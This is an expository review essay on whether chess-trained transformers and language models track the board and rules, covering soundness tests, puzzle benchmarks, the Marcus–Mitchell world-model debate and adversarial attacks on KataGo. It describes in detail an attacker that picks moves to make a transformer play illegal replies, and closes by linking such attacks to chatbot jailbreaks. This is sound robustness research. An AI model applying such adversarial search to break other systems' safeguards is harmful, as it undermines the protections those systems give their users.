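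Two 2026 versions of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* and *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, make a more cautious claim that fits the results better. The 2025 title included the claim that the tests "reveal compositionality", meaning that the network combines simple rules in new ways. The new titles drop this, and the abstracts describe the network's rule-following as robust but its strategic reasoning as "more limited".

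### Soundness

Balogh and Jelasity tested their networks for soundness, which they define formally. Let s be a legal sequence of moves from the start of the game, W(s) the set of legal next moves, and m(s) the move that the model chooses. The model is sound if:

m(s) is in W(s), for every legal sequence s after which the game is not over

One illegal move after a legal sequence proves that a model is not sound, but no number of legal moves can prove that it is. A sound model may still rule out some legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity cite theoretical results showing that no model can always learn the exact set of legal sequences from examples, even when the rules are simple, but that soundness is achievable in principle.

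Mészáros and colleagues' network isn't sound either, since it made illegal moves in ordinary games. To compare the two studies, we therefore need to know how easily each network fails.

### An attacker that looks for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity's networks had 86 million parameters and received only move lists. The researchers trained one network for each combination of six game collections and four training methods. Three collections contained random legal games, the largest with 10 million. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games that Stockfish played against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess.

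Each test began with the first ten moves, five by each player, of a game from the network's training data. An attacker then took over as White, and the network played Black, always choosing its most probable move. The attacker could play only legal moves and succeeded if the network replied with an illegal move or signalled the end of the game too early.

The most effective attacker tried each legal move for White and looked at the network's probabilities for Black's replies. It gave the move this score and played the move with the highest one:

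score = the highest probability that the network gives to any illegal reply

Suppose White has three moves to choose from, and the network's probabilities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| White's move | Most probable legal reply | Most probable illegal reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quiet pawn move | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| A bishop check | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| A knight retreat | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The attacker plays the bishop check, because 0.30 is the highest number in the last column. The network still replies legally, since 0.40 is higher than 0.30. On the next turn, the attacker repeats the procedure from the new position. If it finds a move after which the network gives an illegal reply a probability of 0.45 and no legal reply more than 0.35, the network plays the illegal reply and the attack succeeds.

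The knight retreat would have worked immediately, but the attacker did not choose it because it compares illegal replies only with one another, not with legal ones. It also searches only one reply ahead. A better attacker could therefore succeed more often, so the measured success rates are minimum estimates of the networks' vulnerability. One variant, which added up the probabilities of all illegal replies, raised the success rate against a network trained on human games from about 39% to 48%.

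This attacker needs access to the network's probabilities but no training. It took about 7 to 35 seconds per game on one H100 processor against the networks trained on random games. The adversaries that beat KataGo first had to train for many processor-days.

### Almost the same legality, very different results

Balogh and Jelasity compared this attacker with four simpler ones. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded against two networks trained in the usual way, to predict the next symbol in a move list. On ordinary test games, 99.86% of the first network's moves and 99.85% of the second's were legal.

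| How the attacker chose White's moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| The move the network rated most probable | 17.2% | 28.7% |
| The move the network rated least probable | 51.6% | about 7% |
| The move that most confused a board probe | 54.1% | about 6% |
| The move that made an illegal reply most probable | 97.2% | about 39% |

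If illegal moves were independent of one another, each network would make at least one in about 6% of games with 40 replies. The actual rates differed widely from this and from each other, so a network's average rate of legal moves was a poor predictor of how it would do against an attacker.

Playing the least probable moves, as Vafa and colleagues had done to test Othello-GPT, worked no better than playing random ones. An attack that only leads to unusual positions can therefore greatly underestimate how often a network can fail.

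The high success rates also include many games that ended when the network falsely signaled that the game was over. Like an illegal move, this error disproves soundness, but it doesn't break a rule about how the pieces move. When the most effective attacker faced the network trained on random games, 44.5% of all games ended with an illegal move and 50.2% with a false signal.

When White played the moves rated most probable by the network trained on human games, 21.2% of games ended with a false signal that the game was over and only 3.0% with an illegal move. About 70% of the network's training games had stopped before the rules required it, usually because a player resigned or agreed to a draw. For this network, signalling the end where a human would have resigned is therefore a good prediction, even though it counts as a failure here.

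### Random openings

The network trained on human games did surprisingly well in these tests. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it plays sensible moves, which keep the game in familiar positions. They therefore started new games with random legal moves instead of moves from the training data, and measured how often the attackers succeeded:

| How the attacker chose White's moves | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
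| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Most probable move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Most probable illegal reply | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

After 60 random moves, 30 by each player, the network failed in half the games even against an opponent that played at random. Against an opponent that chose its moves to make it fail, the network failed in 86.4% of games. The unfamiliar opening and the hostile opponent therefore both contributed to the failures.

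Game length may also have mattered. From a familiar opening, games against the random opponent lasted only about 50 more moves on average, presumably because the network soon gave checkmate, which left it fewer chances to make an illegal move. After a random opening, the network may start further from a win, and it may also play worse because it is imitating weak players, as Karvonen's models did. The average training game was about 70 moves long, so a game that begins with 60 random moves also soon reaches lengths that were less common in training.

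The way the network selects its moves also affects how often attacks succeed. When the researchers had it choose at random among its four most probable symbols at each step, weighted by probability, the most effective attacker succeeded in 65% of games from familiar openings.

### Failing after move 150

A second method trained some networks to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves. This teaches the rules more directly, because a good move and a legal blunder count equally. On test games, the network trained this way on human games made legal moves 99.98% of the time, the highest share among the 24 networks. It still failed in 91.4% of games against an opponent that played at random.

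The length of the games probably explains most of this. A network that rates all legal moves equally doesn't favor winning ones, so its games averaged 132 moves after the opening. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many of the networks suddenly became unreliable once a game passed that length. Before that point, networks trained by this method usually stayed reliable for longer than the others.

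Balogh and Jelasity interpret this collapse as a sign that the networks have no abstract representation of the board, since such a representation would not depend on the number of moves played. The networks' design could also explain the collapse. Like GPT-2, they learn a separate list of numbers for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusts the lists for places beyond the longest training game. After move 150, the network receives untrained numbers along with each move, which could ruin its output even if it had tracked the board correctly until then.

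Game length cannot explain all the failures. The researchers trained another 24 networks of the same size, based on LLaMA, and these made most of their errors before move 150. The most effective attacker succeeded in 66% of games against the LLaMA version trained on human games, compared with about 39% for the GPT-2 version.

### A readable board that the network may not use

One of the attackers in the earlier table tried to confuse a linear probe that read the board from the network's last layer. If the network chose its moves using the board that the probe reads, this attack should have caused many illegal moves. It did make the probe less accurate, but against the network trained on human games it succeeded in only about 6% of games, less often than an attacker that played random moves.

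When the attack worked, the probe was usually right about the relevant part of the board. Only 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board as the probe read it, so a program using that board could have identified the other 81% as illegal.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained some networks to report the board position while learning to predict moves. With the largest game collections, the probe then identified the contents of almost every square correctly. The most effective attacker still succeeded in about 35% of games against the version trained on human games, only slightly less often than without the extra training.

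To see why, the researchers calculated how the numbers in the last layer would have to change to improve the probe's reading of the board, and how to improve the predicted move. The two directions were almost at right angles in every network, so a small change that makes the board easier to read barely improves the choice of move.

These tests are good evidence that the board represented in the last layer has little influence on the move, but they provide less evidence about earlier layers. A network may already have used the board to choose a move before the last layer. Karvonen's edits to the internal boards of his chess models changed their moves in the expected way, which is hard to explain if the board plays no part. His models also differ from these in size and notation, so settling the matter would require running both tests on the same network.

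### Puzzle scores and KinGPT

High scores on chess puzzles can also be misleading about what a model has learned. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested this with KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter language model that reads a FEN string one character at a time and writes a move. Tang trained one version on 13.3 million puzzle positions from Lichess, another on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish, and a third on both.

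Tang compared them with ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on chess games, puzzles and writing about chess. The test used 600 positions in which one side can force checkmate within three moves, none of which were in KinGPT's puzzle training data.

| Model | Legal moves | Correct moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KinGPT, puzzles | 98.5% | 81.7% |
| KinGPT, Stockfish games | 28.3% | 2.2% |
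| KinGPT, both | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| ChessGPT | 83.7% | 27.9% |
| RedPajama, the general model behind ChessGPT | 19.3% | 1.2% |

KinGPT also scored 70.3% on a broader set of puzzles, compared with 53.6% for a chess-trained model of 4 billion parameters on a similar set. Tang concludes that pattern matching explains most of the larger models' success. The comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that a high puzzle score is not enough to show a broad understanding of chess, since a small model with narrow training can also score well. It doesn't show how the larger models got their scores.

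The version trained on Stockfish games may have done poorly because it memorised its training positions. It trained on about 240 times fewer positions than the puzzle version and went through each of them thousands of times. The poor result could also reflect a failure to carry rules over from games to puzzles, and Tang calls the choice of positions a dominant factor in legality. A fair test would train both versions on the same number of positions and try each on games as well as puzzles, whereas Tang used only puzzles.

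Irrelevant changes to the prompt also affected the larger models. Tang sometimes told them how many moves away checkmate was, which does not affect which moves are legal. This lowered RedPajama's share of legal moves from 19.3% to 3.1% but raised that of OpenLLaMa, another general model, from 5.5% to 20.0%. ChessGPT's share fell slightly, to 81.0%.

As a remedy, Tang connected the models to a program that checked each move. If a move was illegal or did not bring checkmate closer, the program explained the problem and listed other legal moves. The model could make up to ten attempts. RedPajama found a legal move in 95.3% of positions, compared with 50.8% with ten attempts and no feedback. Correct moves rose from 2.0% to 21.2%.

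The second gain is weak evidence of chess knowledge, because a model with a list of legal moves can reach 21.2% by guessing. In a position with 35 legal moves, one of them correct, choosing ten different moves at random would find the correct one 29% of the time. The checker makes the output more reliable in the same way that an engine's legal-move filter does.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Much of the conflict between Mészáros and colleagues and Balogh and Jelasity comes from their units. One study reports the share of legal moves, the other the share of games with a failure. If the errors are independent and the network makes 40 moves per game, the first study's figures become:

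| Boards in Mészáros and colleagues' tests | Legal moves | Games with at least one illegal move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard games | 99.92% | 3% |
| More pieces of one kind than at the start | 97.2% | 68% |
| Crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 98% |

The same calculation can convert a failure rate per game into a rate of legal moves. After 60 random moves, the network trained on human games failed in 49.5% of games against an opponent that played randomly. A network that made legal moves 98.3% of the time would fail at that rate over 40 replies. Mészáros and colleagues found legal-move rates in the same range on most of their strange boards. The two networks may therefore be about equally reliable when the opponent is not hostile.

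The attacker may have succeeded because Balogh and Jelasity's networks had to work out the board from a list of moves, while Mészáros and colleagues' network received the board itself. Receiving the board removes one source of error and makes the length of the game irrelevant, but it is not enough to prevent illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues gave general language models randomly built boards, and the models still made illegal moves.

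The kinds of illegal moves also suggest that losing track of the board was only part of the problem. Moving from an empty square or moving the opponent's piece clearly shows that the network was tracking the board incorrectly. But the most common errors were moving a piece that had no legal move, jumping over other pieces and castling illegally, which can result from either an incorrect board or a misapplied rule. The most effective attacker caused a larger share of these errors than the others did.

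The attacker's search is a better-supported explanation. With the same network and the same kind of opening, it raised the failure rate from 49.5% to 86.4%. Mészáros and colleagues chose their test boards in advance, without looking at where their network was likely to fail. Such a test doesn't show how the network would do against an opponent that adapts to it, just as KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not reveal its weakness to the cyclic attack.

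Mészáros and colleagues' network was also about three times as large, and neither study varied network size. KinGPT's 99.5% on new puzzles suggests that a small network can follow the rules well on familiar kinds of boards, but Tang did not test KinGPT on strange boards or against an attacker.

The amount of training data is a less likely explanation, because Mészáros and colleagues' network trained on about 2.6 billion examples, counting repeats, and Balogh and Jelasity's largest dataset provided about 3.4 billion moves over three passes. The target moves came from Stockfish in one study and from people in the other, which could affect what the networks learned. The outputs also differed. Mészáros and colleagues' network can only output a move, so it cannot falsely signal that the game has ended.

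Mészáros and colleagues have released their network, so a first experiment could be to run the most effective attacker against it. This would take little compute. One pass through the network gives the probabilities of all 1,968 moves, so the attacker would need only about 30 passes per turn. If the network failed about as often as Balogh and Jelasity's, the attacker's search would explain most of the apparent disagreement. If it rarely failed, the cause could be the board description, the size of the network or the training data.

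Researchers could separate those by training small and large networks on the same positions and target moves, giving half of the networks at each size move lists and the other half board descriptions. They would run the same attacker against all of them, stop each game before move 150 and count false endings separately. If only the networks with move lists failed often, at both sizes, the main problem would be keeping track of the board. If the networks with board descriptions failed just as often, that would show that an attacker can make a network break the rules even when it doesn't have to remember where the pieces are.

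## The argument over what the failures show

Language models make illegal moves, but people disagree about whether this means that they have no representation of the game. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025) that the illegal moves show they lack such a representation, which he calls a world model. He uses the term to mean a stable internal record of some set of things, which a system updates as they change. In chess, a world model would record where the pieces stand and enough history to apply the rules.

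His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A player can get through the opening from memory, because thousands of games begin alike. Later positions are too varied for that.
2. To keep making legal moves, a player must therefore track the board and apply the rules to it.
3. Language models have trained on the rules and probably on millions of games, but by the middle of a game they often start to make illegal moves.
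4. They have therefore formed no proper model of the board and the rules, and their moves imitate their training data.

In one of his examples, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but made that move in a game. In another, OpenAI's o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was pinned to its king. Acher, who supplied this example, had forced illegal moves from o3 within four and six moves, and saw no progress among reasoning models.

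Acher's verdict is out of date. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning later made no illegal moves in 500 positions that followed random openings. If its true rate of illegal moves were 0.6%, it would get through 500 positions without one only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably lower. Recalling openings can't explain this result. But the same model did make illegal moves in some randomly built positions, so the third premise still holds for sufficiently unusual positions.

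The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the conclusion. A system will move legally if its internal board is correct, the rules it has learned are correct, and it uses both to choose the move. An illegal move shows that at least one of these conditions failed on that turn. It doesn't show which one, or that the system has no internal board. Illegal moves are enough to establish the claim in the essay's title, that models of the world are not robust. The essay's stronger claim, that language models lack world models and do everything by mimicry, needs more evidence.

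A defender of the argument can answer that it rests on a pattern rather than single mistakes. Illegal moves become more common as positions become less familiar, although the rules stay the same. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their most robust evidence of a failure to generalise, but they conclude only that the models don't reliably apply the rules in unfamiliar positions.

They define memorisation as doing well on the kinds of positions in the training data, and generalisation as doing well on other kinds. But a program that worked out every move from the rules would also do well in familiar openings, so a high score there doesn't show that a model is recalling moves.

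The moves used to test a model also affect what its failures show. In *LLMs aren't world models*, yosefk (2025) describes playing weak moves on purpose because a language model has seen the good opening moves many times. Weak moves lead to less familiar positions, but they also suggest that the players are weak. Karvonen's chess models played worse than they could when games contained such signs. A model's bad moves in this kind of test may therefore be accurate imitations of weak play. Illegal moves are harder to explain this way because records of human games contain almost none.

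### Partial models

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the question needs a clearer definition. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), she describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can help answer. She illustrates it with the solar system, and the last column of this table applies it to chess.

| Kind of model | Solar system | Chess |
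| --- | --- | --- |
| Look-up table | Memorised answers to fixed questions | What usually follows 1. e4 e5? |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Which piece is on e4? |
| Orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets | Where will the planets be tomorrow? | Where will the pieces be after these three moves? |
| Simulator | What if the Sun were heavier? | Which moves would be legal if the knights and bishops swapped places? |

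A system can have a model at one level without having one at the next. Othello-GPT, trained on random games, kept an internal board up to date and used it to choose moves, so it reached at least the third level for Othello. GPT-4 failed at the fourth level, doing little better than guessing when Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues swapped the knights and bishops in chess.

Mitchell was not impressed by the first evidence from Othello-GPT, because a powerful probe might have computed the board state itself. The later success of linear probes changed her mind, she writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), and she and her collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. But she also takes seriously the finding that the network seems to combine many local rules, which she compares to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. Such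 a network might almost always be right on the usual board and still be useless on a 10-by-10 one.

Mitchell finds no strong evidence yet that language models have abstract world models, and mixed evidence from networks trained on a single game. So she and Marcus both expect failures in unfamiliar positions, but they disagree about the cause. She thinks a network can hold real information about the board as many rules that each cover a small part of it.

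The pattern of errors fits her account better. On randomly built boards, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made hardly any illegal moves unless its king was in check. A model that could only imitate familiar games should have had trouble whether or not its king was in check. GPT-5 seems to apply the rules for moving pieces quite generally, but the rule about check much less reliably.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the most sceptical view of language models to "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. The Othello network that still made legal moves after an opening that was missing from its training data can't have relied on such a table.

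A formal definition helps to show what is still in dispute. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), a network that computes a function f uses a world model if f can be split into two steps that pass through a representation of the world. For a chess network that receives a move list, this means roughly:

f(move list) = h(g(move list))

Here g turns the move list into an internal board, and h chooses a move from that board. Researchers use probes to look for g, and they edit the internal board to test whether h uses it. The chess results of Karvonen and of Balogh and Jelasity seem to conflict on whether h uses the board. If the equation must hold for every possible game, a single exception makes it false, so for real networks it is more useful to ask how often it holds and in which positions.

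Marcus can reply that the purpose of a world model is to make a system reliable. Someone who depends on a chess program gains little from learning that its illegal move came from a partial model. Balogh and Jelasity's attackers also found failures in every network they tested, as Marcus would expect.

The best reply to Marcus is that reliability comes in degrees and has been rising. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point years earlier, arguing that newer models keep succeeding at tasks Marcus had used to show the limits of older ones. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted this was true "as far as it goes". Improvement on old examples makes it risky to infer a permanent limit from any one set of failures, though it doesn't show that a model will handle the next strange position.

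The term "world model" has also become vaguer. Jiang (2026) reports in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* that, by August 2026, Mitchell thought it had come to stand for everything current AI lacks. If people use the term that way, "language models lack world models" is true by definition, and no chess result could test it.

### Marcus's remedy

Marcus has since focused more on what should be added to language models. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) recommend combining neural networks with symbolic systems, programs that use explicit facts and rules. They argue that reliable answers about objects require world models, and that such combinations can provide them.

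In May 2026, Marcus (2026) called AI companies' growing use of such tools "absolute vindication". That November, he said in an interview that companies had been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 and did not want to admit it (Infobae, *"La gran mentira" de la IA*, 2026).

Tang's move checker made language models' chess moves legal much more often, which supports part of this argument. But outside code can't explain GPT-5's record after random openings, because the model had no tools in that test.

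KataGo already uses the proposed remedy, a neural network combined with exact rules in ordinary code, but it still lost to the cyclic and gift attacks. Belle and Marcus themselves say the combination is probably necessary but not sufficient.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine may fail because of limits on its performance rather than a lack of competence, and that fair tests should put people and machines under similar constraints.

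One of Firestone's examples concerns images that look like noise to people but that a machine confidently labels as an object. The machine had to choose from a fixed list of labels, but people had not been asked to do the same, so their different responses don't necessarily show that machines see nothing like we do. When he and a colleague asked people to guess the machine's label, the guesses were much better than chance.

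Several chess results fit the distinction. GPT-4o played better after repeating the game so far, Karvonen's models played better after his edit towards stronger play, and GPT-5 played better with more reasoning. In all three cases, the models could play better than their weaker results suggested.

This argument can excuse any failure, because a defender can always say that the model knew the rule but something got in the way. Researchers can test the claim by naming the suspected obstacle in advance, removing it and checking whether the failure disappears. For GPT-5, removing the limit on reasoning eliminated most of the illegal moves but not all of them. For KataGo, even a billion visits per move did not save the lost ring games that the researchers tried, so too little search was not the main problem there.

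Successes can also mislead, because a system can look more competent than it is when almost any move is legal, as in the game with columns of discs.

### The same argument applied to people

If poor results on strange boards prove that a player has no model of the game, the argument should apply to people too. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the boards from memory. On middlegame positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others. A later review by Fernand Gobet and Simon found that stronger players keep a small advantage even on random boards.

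The master's memory therefore depended heavily on familiar patterns, but the master still knew how a bishop moves, so a person can rely on patterns and also know the rules. Mitchell likewise suspects that people use a mix of abstract models and rules of thumb. She suggests that limited memory and speed force people to form more general ideas, whereas a large network can store an enormous number of specific rules.

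Strong human players also make illegal moves, especially in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. At the 2017 World Blitz Championship, Magnus Carlsen put the grandmaster Ernesto Inarkiev in check, and Inarkiev replied by giving check, which left his own king under attack. Carlsen, then world champion, moved his king instead of claiming the illegal move.

It is hard to say how often people try to make illegal moves. Game records usually leave out illegal moves that players take back or that software refuses, so they hide human errors much as a legal-move filter hides a network's. Studies of blindfold chess, in which players don't see the board, mostly count bad legal moves. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst reported in 2003 that grandmasters made serious mistakes more often in rapid games than in slow ones, but hardly more often in blindfold rapid games than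 in rapid games where they could see the board.

These comparisons are unfair. Chase and Simon's players had to remember a board, while a model that receives a FEN string can refer to it throughout. A person who reads the string without setting up the pieces would be a closer match. A model that receives only a move list is more like a blindfold player. A language model with minimal reasoning also has less chance to check its move than a player in a slow game, although it may have trained on far more games than any person could play.

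The kind of error matters as well. People also make o3's mistake of moving a pinned pawn, but it would be much stranger for an experienced player who can see the board to slide a queen through a knight. A useful experiment would be to give club players the randomly built positions that Pleiss and colleagues used, some on a board and some as FEN strings, with a few seconds for each. If the players also made most of their illegal moves in check, the models' errors in check would be weaker evidence that they have no model of the game.

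Wu estimates that a notable large ring appears in top professional play only once every few years, so human Go players see few of them too. People usually understand the danger after a few examples, whereas KataGo needed many added positions and still failed on new variations.

### Wrong estimates and missing goals

It is tempting to say that a program which throws away a won game has lost sight of the goal. For an engine, this is usually the wrong diagnosis, because its training and its search both aim at winning. Suppose that KataGo has to choose between saving a ring and playing elsewhere (the numbers are invented):

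| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning | True chance against the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Save the ring | 99.2% | close to 100% |
| Play elsewhere | 99.4% | close to 0% |

A program whose only goal is to win will play elsewhere because it estimates that move to be slightly better. The mistake is in the estimate, not the goal. If this explanation is right, KataGo should choose the winning move once more search improves its estimates, since search doesn't change its goal. It did so in most of the lost games in which the researchers gave it far more visits.

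AlphaGo's crude threats in its lost game against Lee Sedol, by contrast, came partly from its goal, which ignored the margin of defeat.

Goals are harder to identify in language models, whose basic training rewards predicting text, even when the best prediction is a bad move. GPT-4o drew most of its games against an opponent that played random moves, perhaps because it wasn't trying to win or because it couldn't plan a checkmate. Researchers could test this by giving it positions where checkmate is one move away. If it usually played the checkmate, the problem would more likely be planning.

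### Is KataGo superhuman?

After Pelrine's wins, some people concluded that probably no Go program was superhuman. Others thought this misleading, because a computer had found the strategy using up to 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. On this view, Pelrine carried out an attack that people had not found on their own.

The reply was that chess players prepare with computers all the time and still get credit for their wins. Pelrine also had to apply the plan himself. But this differs from ordinary preparation. A novice could hardly beat Carlsen by using any weaknesses a computer found in his play, whereas the cyclic adversary won even though it was only as strong as a novice against people.

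A single rating can't describe these results. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which on the Elo scale would put it about 620 points above KataGo:

400 × log₁₀(97.3 ÷ 2.7) ≈ 620

The adversary beats KataGo and novices beat the adversary, but KataGo would beat any novice who didn't know the attack. These results form a circle, whereas Elo ratings assume that results mostly follow a single order of strength.

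Wu avoided this problem when he told *Nature* in 2024 that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst case. Both parts of that description are needed, because Shin Jin-seo took a handicap to beat KataGo with ordinary play, while Pelrine could beat it with the cyclic attack even after giving it a handicap.

A game is solved when the result of perfect play is known. Nobody had solved Go on a full-sized board, so it was inaccurate to describe the attack as "unsolving" Go, as some people did.

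### From Go to other AI systems

Wang and colleagues conclude that even systems that are superhuman on average can fail in surprising ways. Tseng and colleagues go further. They had expected defence to be easy in Go, so they take the failure of their repairs as a sign that making AI systems robust will be hard in general. Gleave told *Nature* that if researchers can't fix the problem in Go, they have little chance of soon fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its own restrictions.

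Marcus also connects the two. He argues that a chatbot can't reliably follow a ban on helping with weapons because it has no proper model of biology or of the conversation it is in. KataGo complicates this argument because its code contains an exact model of the board, yet opponents can still exploit it.

Average results can hide weaknesses in other AI systems too, as Balogh and Jelasity's attacks on quite different networks suggest, but the success rates against KataGo don't carry over. The attackers could play against a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and they had a hundred moves or more in each game to set a trap. A company that runs a chatbot can watch for attacks, block users and update the model. But it has to defend against many more kinds of input than a Go program does, and it often has no exact rule for deciding whether an answer was a failure.
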